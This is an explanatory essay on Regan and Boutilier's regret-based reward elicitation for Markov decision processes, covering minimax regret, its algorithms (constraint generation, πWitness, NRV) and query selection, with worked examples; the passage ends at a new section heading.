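# Regan and Boutilier on regret-based reward elicitation for Markov decision processes

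## How should a planner act when the reward function is only partly known?

Regret-based reward elicitation is a method for automated planning in which the planner only partly knows the preferences of the person it plans for. The planner uses what it knows so far to compute the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, then asks the person only questions whose answers could reduce that loss. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier developed the method at the University of Toronto between 2009 and 2011. Boutilier was then a professor of computer science there and is now Principal Scientist at Google, according to Google Research's *Craig Boutilier* page. Regan was Boutilier's doctoral student. He completed a PhD on eliciting preferences for sequential decisions in 2013 and then took a job at Google, according to the University of Toronto's *Craig Boutilier's Current and Recent Students*.

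Regan and Boutilier developed this work in four conference papers. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, from the 2009 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), sets out the criterion and how to choose questions. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, from the 2010 AAAI conference, is about finding faster algorithms. Two more papers appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2011. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* is about keeping the computation fast during questioning, and *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* covers rewards that are sums of separate terms.

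### Policies and their value

All four papers use the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each possible next state when the planner takes a given action in a given state. It also has a reward function r(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ.

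One of Regan and Boutilier's test problems models a system that helps people with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. The state records how many steps the person has completed, how long the current step has taken, and whether a prompt has already failed. The system can wait, prompt more or less intrusively, or call a caregiver. Finishing the task earns a large reward, while delays and intrusive prompts reduce the total reward.

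A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. Its value is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. There is a convenient way to rewrite that sum. Fix a policy and a starting distribution, and let

f(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the process is in s and the policy takes a, at step t).

These numbers are the policy's occupancy frequencies (the 2009 paper has "visitation frequencies"). Over all state-action pairs they add up to 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 the total is 10. Now add up the rewards by state-action pair instead of by time step:

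value = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(s, a at step t) · r(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ f(s, a) · r(s, a) = r · f.

So the value of a policy is linear in the reward function. The frequencies f depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the rewards, so a planner can compute f exactly without knowing the rewards, and r is the only unknown. Regan and Boutilier treat policies and frequencies as interchangeable, since dividing f(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives the probability that the policy chooses a there. For a vector to be the f of some policy, the discounted flow into each state has to match the flow out of it, which gives one linear equation per state. F is the set of vectors that satisfy these equations.

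### Why not just write the rewards down?

A system can often learn transition probabilities from data, but Regan and Boutilier point out that it can learn rewards from experience only for simple objectives with observable metrics. Usually someone has to specify the rewards, and the 2009 paper gives three reasons why this goes badly.

People cannot put precise numbers on their preferences. A caregiver may be sure that a long delay is worse than a gentle prompt without knowing whether it is twice or five times as bad. There are also far too many numbers to ask for, since a reward function has an entry for every state-action pair, and even the hand-washing problem has about 3,000 of them. People also confuse immediate reward with long-term value. If a caregiver is asked how good it is that the person has reached the second-to-last step, the answer will probably reflect that the task is nearly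 done. The planner already calculates what each state leads to, so using that answer as a reward would count the same benefit twice.

Users also differ, so the process may have to start again with each new one. But finding a good policy rarely requires a complete reward function, because many of its entries don't affect which policy is best.

Regan and Boutilier therefore replace the single reward function with a feasible reward set R, which contains every reward function consistent with what the system knows so far. The result is an imprecise-reward MDP (IRMDP). They describe R by linear inequalities, which can express several kinds of information. An expert's statement that some reward lies between 2 and 5 gives two inequalities, and a "yes" to the question "Is r(s, a) at least b?" gives one. If a user prefers policy f to policy g, then r · f ≥ r · g, which is also a linear inequality because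 a policy's value is linear in r. Watching an expert act, as in inverse reinforcement learning (inferring rewards from behaviour), gives the same kind of constraint if we assume the expert's policy is at least as good as the alternatives. Geometrically, R is a bounded convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each new answer cuts off part of it.

The transition probabilities, meanwhile, count as known throughout. That is a real restriction.

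### Regret, max regret, minimax regret

"The best policy" is not well defined for a set of reward functions R, because the policy that is best under one member of R may be poor under another. Regan and Boutilier address this in three steps.

The regret of policy f under reward function r is the value it gives up compared with the best policy for that r:

Regret(f, r) = max over g in F of (r · g − r · f).

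The max regret of f is its largest regret over the feasible reward set:

MR(f, R) = max over r in R of Regret(f, r).

Minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any policy can achieve, and the criterion says to choose a policy that achieves it:

MMR(R) = min over f in F of MR(f, R).

The last formula can be read as a game. The planner commits to f. An adversary who has seen f then chooses a feasible reward function, and the best policy g for it, so that g's value exceeds f's by as much as possible. That difference is the planner's loss. The adversary is only a device for finding the worst case. If the loss is at most ε, then f is within ε of optimal for the user's true reward function, whichever member of R that is.

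### A worked example

One example is an MDP with a single state, three actions and γ = 0.9. The occupancy frequencies total 10, and a policy divides those 10 units among the actions. Action A gives a reward of 0.4 per step. The planner knows only that the per-step reward is between 0.3 and 1.0 for action B and between −1.0 and 0.2 for action C.

Always playing A is worth 4 for certain, while always playing B could be worth anything from 3 to 10. C is worth at most 2, so it is never the best choice.

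A planner who wants the highest guaranteed value plays A, which guarantees 4, while B guarantees only 3. But if B in fact yields 1.0, the planner has collected 4 when it could have collected 10, so A's max regret is 6. Always playing B has a max regret of only 1, because in the worst case B yields 0.3 and the planner collects 3 instead of 4.

The planner can lower its max regret further by playing B with probability p at each step and A otherwise. If B's reward is 1.0, the regret is 6(1 − p), because always playing A would lose 6 units of value and the planner plays A on a fraction 1 − p of the steps. If B's reward is 0.3, the regret is p. Rewards between 0.3 and 1.0 produce less regret than the larger of these two regrets. Raising p lowers the first regret and raises the second, so max regret is smallest when 6(1 − p) = p. This gives p = 6/7 and a max regret of 6/7.

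| Policy | Lowest value | Highest value | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Always B | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Always C | −10 | 2 | 20 |
| B with probability 6/7, otherwise A | 3.14 | 9.14 | 0.86 |

### Maximin

The rule that chose A is called maximin, and it selects the policy with the highest worst-case value. Most earlier work on MDPs with uncertain parameters used it, usually for uncertain transition probabilities. Regan and Boutilier reject it for rewards because it optimises against the worst reward function in the set and so produces conservative policies.

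Maximin is criticized as conservative because its choice can be determined by reward functions under which every policy does badly, although the planner can do little about them. Boutilier's (2009) lecture slides, *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, give an example with three possible utility functions. Decision D2 is worth 7, 7 and 1 under them, and decision D3 is worth 2 under all three. Maximin chooses D3, which gains 1 unit over D2 under the third function but loses 5 under each of the others. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best possible one under the same reward function, so a scenario in which every policy does badly counts for little. It chooses D2, which has a max regret of 1, compared with 6 for D3.

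Still, maximin is the right rule for someone who cares about the worst-case total itself. If a total below 4 meant bankruptcy in the A/B/C example, always playing A would be the only sensible policy, because the minimax-regret mixture can fall to 3.14. Maximin is also easier to compute. Linear programming can find the maximin policy, whereas finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, as Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009. Regan and Boutilier also claim, based on experiments, that regret is a much better guide than maximin to which question to ask next.

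### Expected value

A Bayesian would object that both rules focus on the worst case, and would instead put a probability distribution (a prior) on the feasible reward functions and maximise expected value. This is simple in an MDP because value is linear in the reward. The expected value of a policy is r̄ · f, where r̄ is the average reward function under the prior, so the planner can solve an ordinary MDP with r̄ as the reward function.

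Suppose B's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 1.0. Its average is 0.65, so the Bayesian plays B at every step and earns 6.5 on average. This loses about 0.07 on average compared with a planner who knew the true reward. The minimax-regret mixture loses about 0.43 on average but cuts the largest possible loss from 1 to 0.86. For anyone who believes the prior, that reduction doesn't justify the higher average loss. But the Bayesian can lose much more if the prior is wrong. One whose prior puts B's average just below 0.4 plays A at every step and can lose as much as 6.

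The dispute is therefore mostly about how far to trust a prior. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) accept that Bayesian methods may be entirely appropriate where someone can quantify the uncertainty, but argue that often nobody can. Reasonable priors over the utility functions of a wide class of users are hard to build and compute with, while upper and lower bounds are easy to obtain. They add that a policy that is near-optimal on average is little comfort to a user for whom it turns out badly. Procurement clients had complained about this because they wanted a guarantee, rather than good odds, that they were not leaving money on the table. Max regret provides such a guarantee and also bounds the expected loss under any prior on the feasible set.

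Boutilier's earlier paper, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats preference elicitation as planning under probabilistic uncertainty. According to the slides, regret can guide questioning effectively even when priors are available.

### The objection from added options

Decision theorists have long objected that minimax regret can reverse its ranking of two options when a third is added.

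Suppose there are two feasible reward functions. Policy X is worth 6 under the first and 2 under the second, while policy Y is worth 3 and 4. If only these two policies are available, X's regrets are 0 and 2 and Y's are 3 and 0, so X has the lower max regret. Now suppose a third policy, Z, is also available, worth 0 under the first reward function and 8 under the second.

| Policy | Value under r₁, r₂ | Max regret without Z | Max regret with Z |
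|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 0, 8 | not available | 6 |

Y now beats both X and Z. X and Y have not changed, but adding Z raises the standard of comparison under the second reward function from 4 to 8, which raises X's maximum regret more than Y's. This reversal violates a principle sometimes called Chernoff's condition, which says that an option worth choosing from a long menu should remain so on any shorter menu that still contains it. The violation is a textbook failing, and *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington problem set, has students construct an example.

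Adding Z does not change how maximin or expected value ranks X and Y. Maximin compares policies by their own worst values, so it prefers Y to X. Expected value at even odds is 4 for X and 3.5 for Y, so it prefers X. Minimax regret keeps the defect even if mixtures are allowed. An even mixture of X and Z has a max regret of 3, lower than that of any of the three pure policies, but adding Z still reverses the order of X and Y.

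A new option can change the ranking only if it is the best one under some feasible reward function, because regret compares each policy only with the best one. In the earlier example, removing action C leaves the max regrets of A and B unchanged.

Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the related charge that the criterion is too cautious. They do not argue that the reversal is rational, but defend the criterion because it bounds the loss without needing a prior. That seems a fair reply for a system that can go on asking questions. If the max regret of the chosen policy is down to ε, the user loses at most ε through any inconsistency in how the system arrived at that policy. The reply is much weaker for a system that must act at once while max regret is still large. In the example with Z, the bound on the loss from choosing Y is 4, and the best outcome is worth 8.

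### From Savage to sequential decisions

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the criterion in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Regan and Boutilier note in their 2009 paper that he suggested the rule without endorsing it, and the preface to the second edition of his *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices". By then Savage held that a careful study of statistical decisions leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities, and so to the Bayesian view.

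Boutilier's Toronto work used regret to handle a decision system's uncertainty about what the user wants. Economists and statisticians had applied regret to ignorance about the state of the world, or had used it to describe how people feel about chances they missed. Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003) studied "standard gamble" questions, which ask whether the user would rather have a given outcome for sure or a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. It showed how to find the best next question in polynomial time under several measures of improvement. In the same year, *Constraint-based Optimization with the Minimax Decision Criterion*, by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, applied regret to problems such as product configuration, where the options are combinations of features subject to hard constraints. A 2005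 sequel, *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, added questions to the user, and the 2006 article combined the two papers. These configuration problems could be large, and one car-rental example in Boutilier's slides has 61 billion possible configurations and 150 unknown utility parameters.

Each of those decisions, though, is made once and gives the user one outcome. The definitions stay almost the same for MDPs, with r · f replacing the utility of a single outcome, but the planner now chooses a policy. Because a policy may randomise, the options form a continuum. A single unknown reward also affects the value of every policy that ever collects it, in proportion to how often the policy does so.

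## How is the minimax-regret policy computed?

Planners usually solve an MDP with dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, so they can choose the best action one state at a time. When transition probabilities are uncertain, planners often use a version in which an adversary picks the worst probabilities separately at each step. Using this method for regret can give the wrong answer, because it lets the adversary change the reward function at every step, while a real user has only one.

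In the A/B/C example, A gives a reward of 0.4 per step and B gives between 0.3 and 1.0. Suppose the planner plays B with probability 6/7 and A otherwise, and the adversary can choose B's reward separately at each step. When the planner plays A, the adversary sets B's reward to 1.0, which adds 0.6 to the regret. When the planner plays B, the adversary sets B's reward to 0.3, which adds 0.1. The total expected regret is 1.71, twice the policy's true max regret of 6/7. Mixing no longer helps under these rules, so the planner would always play B, which has a true max regret of 1.

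*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) uses dynamic programming anyway and reduces the error by letting the adversary change the parameters only every n steps. In its tests, a larger n gave better policies but increased computation time. The paper also claims to prove that n = 1 is exact if the parameters of each state-action pair vary independently. That can't be right in general, because the rewards of B and C vary independently and the step-by-step game still gives 1. The regret of a step depends on what the best policy would have earned, which depends on the rewards of actions the planner didn't take.

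### Constraint generation

Regan and Boutilier keep one reward function for the whole process. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* they start from an optimisation problem with two unknowns, the planner's policy f and a number δ that stands for its max regret:

minimise δ, subject to δ ≥ r · g − r · f for every r in R and every g in F, with f in F.

The objective and constraints are linear in f and δ, so this would be an ordinary linear program if it didn't have infinitely many constraints. But a finite number is enough. For a fixed f, regret is the maximum of functions that are linear in r, so it is convex in r, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. The program therefore needs only the corners of R, each paired with the best policy for that reward function. There can still be a huge number of corners. For example, if each of n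 rewards has its own interval, R has 2ⁿ corners, which is more than a million for 20 unknown rewards.

Most of these constraints have no effect on the answer, so Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation, which adds constraints only as needed. The method alternates between two problems. The master linear program contains only the constraints found so far, and solving it gives a policy f and a value of δ. The subproblem then finds the adversary's best reply to f, which is the r and g that maximize r · g − r · f. If this regret is larger than δ, the pair becomes a new constraint and the planner solves the master program again. Otherwise, no constraint is violated and f is the minimax-regret policy.

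The A/B/C example takes three rounds, starting from a guess of always playing A.

| Round | Planner's policy | δ in the master program | Adversary's reward for B | Policy's max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always A | 0 (no constraints yet) | 1.0 | 6 |
| 2 | Always B | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | B with probability 6/7, otherwise A | 0.86 | 0.3 or 1.0 | 0.86 |

The first reply adds the constraint δ ≥ 6(1 − p), where p is the probability of playing B. Setting p = 1 brings δ down to 0, so the planner switches to always playing B. The second reply adds δ ≥ p. The smallest δ that satisfies both constraints is 6/7, at p = 6/7, and the adversary can't do better than that against the mixture.

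The method also bounds the minimax regret before it finishes. The master program has only some of the constraints, so its δ is a lower bound, and the max regret of any policy is an upper bound. After round 2, for instance, the planner knows that the minimax regret is between 0 and 1.

### The adversary's problem

The master program is easy to solve, but the subproblem is hard because it multiplies two unknowns, r and g. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state-action pair gets a variable that is 1 if the adversary's policy takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. Other variables represent the rewards and the value of each state. For the action the adversary takes, the constraints force the state's value to equal the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. A large constant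 removes this requirement for the other actions. The objective is then the value of the adversary's policy minus r · f, which is linear.

The exact 2009 method searches over combinations of zeros and ones, which can take exponential time. Xu and Mannor proved that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. In practice, the exact method suits only small MDPs.

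Regan and Boutilier also tried a linear relaxation, which lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values and so makes the subproblem an ordinary linear program. The relaxation can overstate a policy's max regret because the adversary can then use solutions that don't correspond to any real policy. In their tests, the average error was well under 10%.

### Nondominated policies

In 2010 Regan and Boutilier found a way to avoid the integer program. Whichever reward function the adversary picks, it does best to pair it with a policy that is optimal for that function. The adversary's policy is therefore always nondominated, meaning that it is optimal for at least one feasible reward function. Given a list Γ of the nondominated policies, the planner can go through them one at a time and solve

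maximise r · g − r · f over r in R.

With g fixed, only the rewards are unknown, so each problem is a small linear program. The largest optimal value across these problems is the max regret of f. In the A/B/C example, the list needs only two policies, always A and always B, because C is never the best action.

Regan and Boutilier compared the two versions on random MDPs with five actions and three to seven states. Once the list of nondominated policies was available, the small linear programs took about a tenth as long as the integer program. Xu and Mannor had already proposed putting all the nondominated policies into one large linear program, which took more than 100 seconds to solve on MDPs with over 1,000 such policies.

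The harder question is how to get the list. Regan and Boutilier borrowed an idea from partially observable MDPs, in which the planner can't see the current state and works with a probability distribution over states. The value of a policy is linear in that distribution, just as it is linear in the reward function here. They adapted a known algorithm called Witness and named the result πWitness. It works as follows:

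1. Pick any feasible reward function and solve the ordinary MDP for it. Put the optimal policy on the list, and also on an agenda of policies to examine.
2. Take a policy f from the agenda. For each state s and action a, consider a small variation on f that takes action a first if the process starts in s, and follows f from then on.
3. Use a linear program to search R for a "witness", a reward function under which this variation is worth more than every policy on the list.
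4. If there is a witness, solve the MDP for it, add the optimal policy to the list and the agenda, and search again with the same variation. If there is none, go on to the next variation. Stop when the agenda is empty.

This finds every policy that belongs on the list because of a standard result about MDPs that if a policy is not optimal for a given reward function, changing a single action can improve it. Regan and Boutilier use this result to prove that, as long as the list is incomplete, at least one variation on a listed policy has a witness.

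Suppose πWitness starts the A/B/C example with B's reward at 0.35, where always playing A is optimal. If B's reward is 1.0, playing B once and then A is worth 4.6, more than the 4 from always playing A. So B = 1.0 is a witness, and solving the MDP with that reward adds the policy of always playing B to the list. No variation on either policy beats both of them anywhere in R, so the algorithm stops.

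### Why the number of unknown rewards matters most

πWitness runs in time polynomial in the number of states, actions, constraints on R and nondominated policies. It solves one MDP for each policy it finds. This is consistent with the NP-hardness result, because the number of nondominated policies can be exponential. But in any class of MDPs where that number stays polynomial, computing minimax regret takes polynomial time.

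The length of the list depends mostly on the reward dimension, which is the number of independent unknown parameters in the reward function. Regan and Boutilier tested this on MDPs whose states consist of binary attributes and whose reward is a sum of terms, one for each relevant attribute. Each term has two unknown parameters. For each dimension, the table gives averages over 20 random MDPs with 64 states.

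| Reward dimension | Nondominated policies | πWitness run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 760 | 1,178 |
| 8 | 6,116 | 80,642 |

The last run time is more than 22 hours. Results also varied a lot between MDPs, with a standard deviation at dimension 8 nearly as large as the mean. The number of states mattered far less. When the reward depended on two attributes, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from about 3.5 to 11, and the run time from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds.

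A policy gets onto the list of nondominated policies only if some change in the rewards makes it optimal. If the rewards can change in only a few ways, even a large MDP can have a short list. But if every state-action pair has its own unknown reward, an MDP with just seven states can have more than 1,000 nondominated policies. So the method depends on reward functions having a compact structure, which Regan and Boutilier argue is common in practice.

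### Using only part of the list

A partial list of policies can be good enough. Its error depends on ε, the largest difference in value, across the set R of feasible reward functions, between the optimal policy and the best policy on the list. Regan and Boutilier prove that the partial list understates minimax regret by at most ε, and that the policy chosen using it has a max regret at most 2ε above the minimum.

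In the A/B/C example, suppose the list contains only the policy "always B". The largest difference is at B = 0.3, where "always A" is worth 4 and "always B" is worth 3, so ε = 1. The planner would always play B and calculate a minimax regret of 0, although the true value is 6/7. The policy's actual max regret is 1, which is only 1/7 above the minimum.

The second bound can be tightened from 2ε to ε. The max regret computed from the partial list is at most ε below the chosen policy's actual max regret, and it can't be higher than the true minimax regret. The policy's actual max regret is therefore at most ε above the true minimax regret.

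The order in which policies join the list makes a big difference. Regan and Boutilier had πWitness first examine the policies that had most improved the list when they were added. They tested this on random MDPs with five actions and a reward dimension of 6. With 256 states, the relative error in minimax regret fell below 0.02 after 500 policies, and computing minimax regret from those policies took under 0.4 seconds on average. Finding the 500 policies took up to two hours, but the system can do this once, before it asks the user any questions. With 128 states, 300 policies were enough, and the regret computation took under 0.2 seconds.

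Regan and Boutilier could measure the error in these tests because they had already computed the exact minimax regret. But a system that stops πWitness early doesn't have that number, and πWitness doesn't supply ε either, so the bounds exist but their values are unknown.

### The region-vertex algorithm

Regan and Boutilier fixed this in 2011 with the nondominated region vertex (NRV) algorithm, which they adapted from another method for partially observable MDPs. It divides R into regions according to which policy on the current list is best. Within each region, the value of the best listed policy is linear in the reward function, while the value of the best policy overall is convex. The difference is therefore also convex, so it is largest at a corner of the region.

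The algorithm therefore only has to check the corners of the regions. At each corner, it solves the ordinary MDP and compares the optimal value with the best value from the policies on the list. It then adds the optimal policy from the corner with the largest difference, redraws the regions and repeats until the largest difference is below a chosen threshold. The largest difference at each step is ε, so the system always has an error bound.

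In the A/B/C example, the algorithm might start with B's reward at 0.3 and add the policy "always A" to the list. The region of "always A" is then all of R, and the largest difference is 6, at B = 1.0. Adding "always B" splits R in two at B = 0.4, where the policies tie. The difference is now zero at every corner, so the list is complete.

The error bound guarantees that the user's loss is at most ε more than the minimax regret calculated from the partial list. With πWitness alone, a calculated regret of zero might mean that the policy is optimal or that the list is missing an important policy.

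Regan and Boutilier tested NRV on random MDPs with 128 states and reward dimensions of 6 and 8. After 500 policies the error bound was well under 1% of its initial value, and after 2,000 it was close to 0.1%. NRV was also faster than πWitness, but the gap was smaller at dimension 8. One likely reason is that the number of corners can grow very quickly with the dimension.

They also used a version of the hand-washing problem with 3,012 state-action pairs and 12 unknown reward parameters. To compute minimax regret within one second, they had to limit the list to less than 5% of the nondominated policies. Such a short list is too inaccurate to use throughout, so the system revised it while waiting for the user's answers.

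### Later algorithms

Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found a faster way to build the list. Each nondominated policy is optimal on its own region of R, and these regions cover R, meeting only at their boundaries. The algorithm starts in one region, works out its boundaries from the conditions under which its policy is optimal, and crosses each boundary to find the neighbouring policies. The work for each policy doesn't depend on how many others are already on the list, so the total time grows linearly with the number of nondominated policies. In πWitness, by contrast, every search for a witness compares the variation with the whole list so far.

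Oh and Kim also made an approximate version, which follows random straight lines through R and collects the policies it finds. On MDPs with 64 states and a reward dimension of 4, it reduced the error in minimax regret to below 10% in 19 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for πWitness. It reduced the error to below 1% in 33 seconds, while πWitness did not reach that level within the 20-minute limit. However, it needed 575 policies to reach the 10% level, while πWitness needed 56. Having more policies slows every later regret computation, so the faster preparation may not be worth it for a system that must respond quickly to users.

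These MDPs had about 10,700 nondominated policies on average, but Regan and Boutilier found only about 10 with the same number of states and the same nominal dimension. Either the two papers count dimensions differently or the number of nondominated policies depends heavily on how the rewards are generated. The dimension alone is therefore a poor guide to that number.

Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (2016), approximate the list to a precision chosen in advance. They look at how each single change of action would affect a policy's value, group the changes that move it in similar directions, and make all the changes in a group at once. Since the list doesn't depend on any one user's preferences, a system can reuse it for many users.

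More recent work has mostly dealt with uncertain transition probabilities. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013), in *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, extended minimax regret to this case by sampling a finite number of possible MDPs. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, also use a finite set of MDPs and search for the best deterministic policy. Their algorithm fixes or forbids one action at a time. It discards a set of restrictions if, for at least one of the MDPs, even the best policy for that MDP would lose too much under them.

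Lutz and colleagues compared this search with the integer program of Ahmed and colleagues on 13 problems, with a limit of five minutes each. The search proved its answer optimal on nine problems, and the integer program did so on three. On a machine-maintenance problem with 501 states and 18 possible sets of costs, the search took 9 seconds, while the integer program ran out of time.

These results don't carry over directly to Regan and Boutilier's problem. A finite sample of R can miss the corner where a policy's regret is largest, and Lutz and colleagues leave continuous sets of MDPs to future work. Requiring a deterministic policy also raises the lowest possible max regret in the A/B/C example from 6/7 to 1. It even makes the maintenance problem harder to solve. Only the costs are uncertain there, so a planner that may randomise could use the master linear program alone, with one constraint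 for each set of costs.

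## Which questions does the method ask, and how many answers does it need?

If even the minimax-regret policy could cost the user too much, the system needs to learn more about the rewards. Regan and Boutilier do this in a loop:

1. Compute the minimax-regret policy for the current feasible reward set R.
2. If its max regret is at most τ, the largest acceptable loss, stop and use the policy.
3. Otherwise, use the solution just computed to choose a question.
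4. Add the user's answer to R as a linear constraint and return to step 1.

An answer can only remove reward functions from R, so minimax regret can't increase. The user can stop at any point and still have a policy with a known bound on its loss. With a partial list of nondominated policies, the system stops only when the calculated regret plus the list's error ε is at most τ.

### Bound queries

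The 2009 experiments and the later hand-washing simulation use only one kind of question, the bound query, "Is r(s, a) at least b?" A yes adds the constraint r(s, a) ≥ b to R, and a no adds r(s, a) ≤ b.

A bound query seems to ask for a judgement in units that people don't normally think in. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* therefore recasts it as a standard gamble, the kind of question that Wang and Boutilier had used for one-off decisions. Suppose a step's worst possible outcome has a reward of −1 and its best has a reward of 1. To find out whether action B's reward is at least 0.65, the system can ask whether the user would rather have B's outcome for certain or a lottery with an 82.5% chance of the best outcome and a 17.5% chance of the worst. The lottery has an expected reward of 0.825 − 0.175 = 0.65, so someone who maximises expected reward prefers B exactly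 when its reward is above 0.65.

### Choosing the question

The gap of a state-action pair is the width of the range in which its reward can still lie:

Δ(s, a) = max over r in R of r(s, a) − min over r in R of r(s, a).

The simpler of Regan and Boutilier's two selection rules is to halve the largest gap. The system asks about the state-action pair with the largest reward gap, Δ(s, a), and sets b at the midpoint of that pair's reward range. This rule ignores whether the reward affects which policy is best.

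The current solution heuristic takes that into account. Let f be the occupancy frequencies of the planner's minimax-regret policy and g those of the adversary's policy. The system asks about the pair with the largest value of

max{ f(s, a) · Δ(s, a), g(s, a) · Δ(s, a) },

again with b at the midpoint. Because a policy's value is r · f, the product f(s, a) · Δ(s, a) is the amount by which uncertainty about this one reward can change the value of the planner's policy. The second product does the same for the adversary's policy. It matters for actions that the planner rarely takes but that would be the best choice under some feasible rewards. If neither policy ever reaches a pair, its weight is zero, however uncertain its reward is. In their 2011 experiments Regan and Boutilier used a simpler version that weights the gap only by f.

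In the A/B/C example, C has the largest gap, 1.2, while B has a gap of 0.7. Under the largest-gap rule, the system therefore asks first whether C's reward is at least −0.4. Neither answer changes anything, because C is never the best action. The current solution heuristic gives C a weight of zero because neither policy uses it, and A a weight of zero because its reward is known, so the system asks about B.

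| Question about B | Range before the question | Minimax regret after "yes" | Minimax regret after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.65? | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0 | 5/7 |
| At least 0.475? | 0.3 to 0.65 | 0 | 3/7 |
| At least 0.3875? | 0.3 to 0.475 | 3/28 | 0 |

Each row after the first assumes that the previous answer was no. If the first answer is yes, B's reward must be higher than A's 0.4, so always playing B is optimal. The system can then stop, even though B's reward could still be anywhere between 0.65 and 1.0.

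Asking "Is B's reward at least 0.4?" would be better than asking about the midpoint, 0.65. It would settle the matter in one question, since a yes makes B optimal and a no makes A optimal. In the slides for a research proposal, also called *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan suggests measuring a question by how much it would reduce minimax regret, either on average under a prior or after the less helpful answer. By the second measure, asking about 0.4 scores 6/7 and asking about 0.65 scores 1/7. Both measures take more computation than the current solution heuristic, because the system would have to recompute minimax regret for every possible answer to every candidate question. The heuristic needs only the two policies that the system has already found.

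### The 2009 experiments

Regan and Boutilier first tested both rules on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. With the current solution heuristic, max regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The largest-gap rule needed twice as many questions, according to Regan's slides.

The two rules differed even more in how much uncertainty about the rewards they left at the end. The current solution heuristic left 67.8% of the original uncertainty, compared with 15.6% for the largest-gap rule. Asking one midpoint question about each of the 50 rewards would have cut it to 50%. So the heuristic found provably optimal policies while barely reducing the uncertainty about many of the rewards.

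The second test was a server-allocation problem with 900 state-action pairs, in which a system divides computing resources among application servers as demand changes. Max regret was almost zero after about 200 questions, which concerned 12% of the pairs. When Regan and Boutilier used maximin instead of minimax regret to guide the questions, the questions concerned 68% of the pairs.

Choosing questions based on the maximin policy can miss useful ones, as in the A/B/C example. That policy always plays A, whose reward is already known. A system that asks only about the rewards this policy collects will never ask about B, although B could be worth 6 more than A.

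The "almost zero" max regret in the server result is an estimate, because Regan and Boutilier used the linear relaxation, whose error has no guaranteed bound, according to the slides. The test also doesn't show whether people can answer such questions, because the problem involves no human user. The unknown quantity is how useful a given amount of computing power is to each server, which usually has no simple formula but could be worked out by software.

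### Updating the policy list between answers

The hand-washing system suits the method's purpose better, because a caregiver would supply the rewards. But it needs a short list of nondominated policies to respond quickly, and if that list stays fixed and omits the best policy for this user, more answers won't add it.

Regan and Boutilier solve this by changing the list as R shrinks. Some policies that were optimal for a reward function in the original R are no longer optimal for any that remain, so the system can drop them. In the A/B/C example, it can drop "always A" once the user has said that B's reward is at least 0.65. To test a policy, the system solves a small linear program to look for a reward function in R under which the policy is at least as good as every other policy on the list. It also stores the reward function for which it originally found each policy, and if that function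 is still in R, it keeps the policy without this test.

Dropping policies makes room for new ones, which the system finds by running the NRV algorithm on the smaller R. It can do this in the background while the user thinks. If the update isn't finished when the answer arrives, the system can keep using the older list and its error bound.

In the simulation, the system had ten seconds between questions to do this work. The figures below are upper bounds on minimax regret, given as a share of the bound before the first question. They include the error of the list.

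| | Fixed list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to bring the bound down to 20% | almost 35 | about 12 |
| Final result | stalls at about 18% after roughly 40 questions | optimal policy after about 60 questions |

Updating the list clearly works, but it is less clear how much the choice of questions contributed, because both versions used the same selection rule and Regan and Boutilier did not compare it with a simpler one here. Proving that the policy was optimal took 60 questions, or five for each of the 12 reward parameters. Five midpoint questions directly about one parameter would narrow it to 1/32, or about 3%, of its original range, so 60 questions would be enough to learn all 12 quite precisely. The bigger saving in questions came from reducing some 3,000 rewards to 12 parameters and from being able to stop early. A caregiver willing to accept 20% of the initial regret bound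 would answer about 12 questions.

### Rewards that are sums

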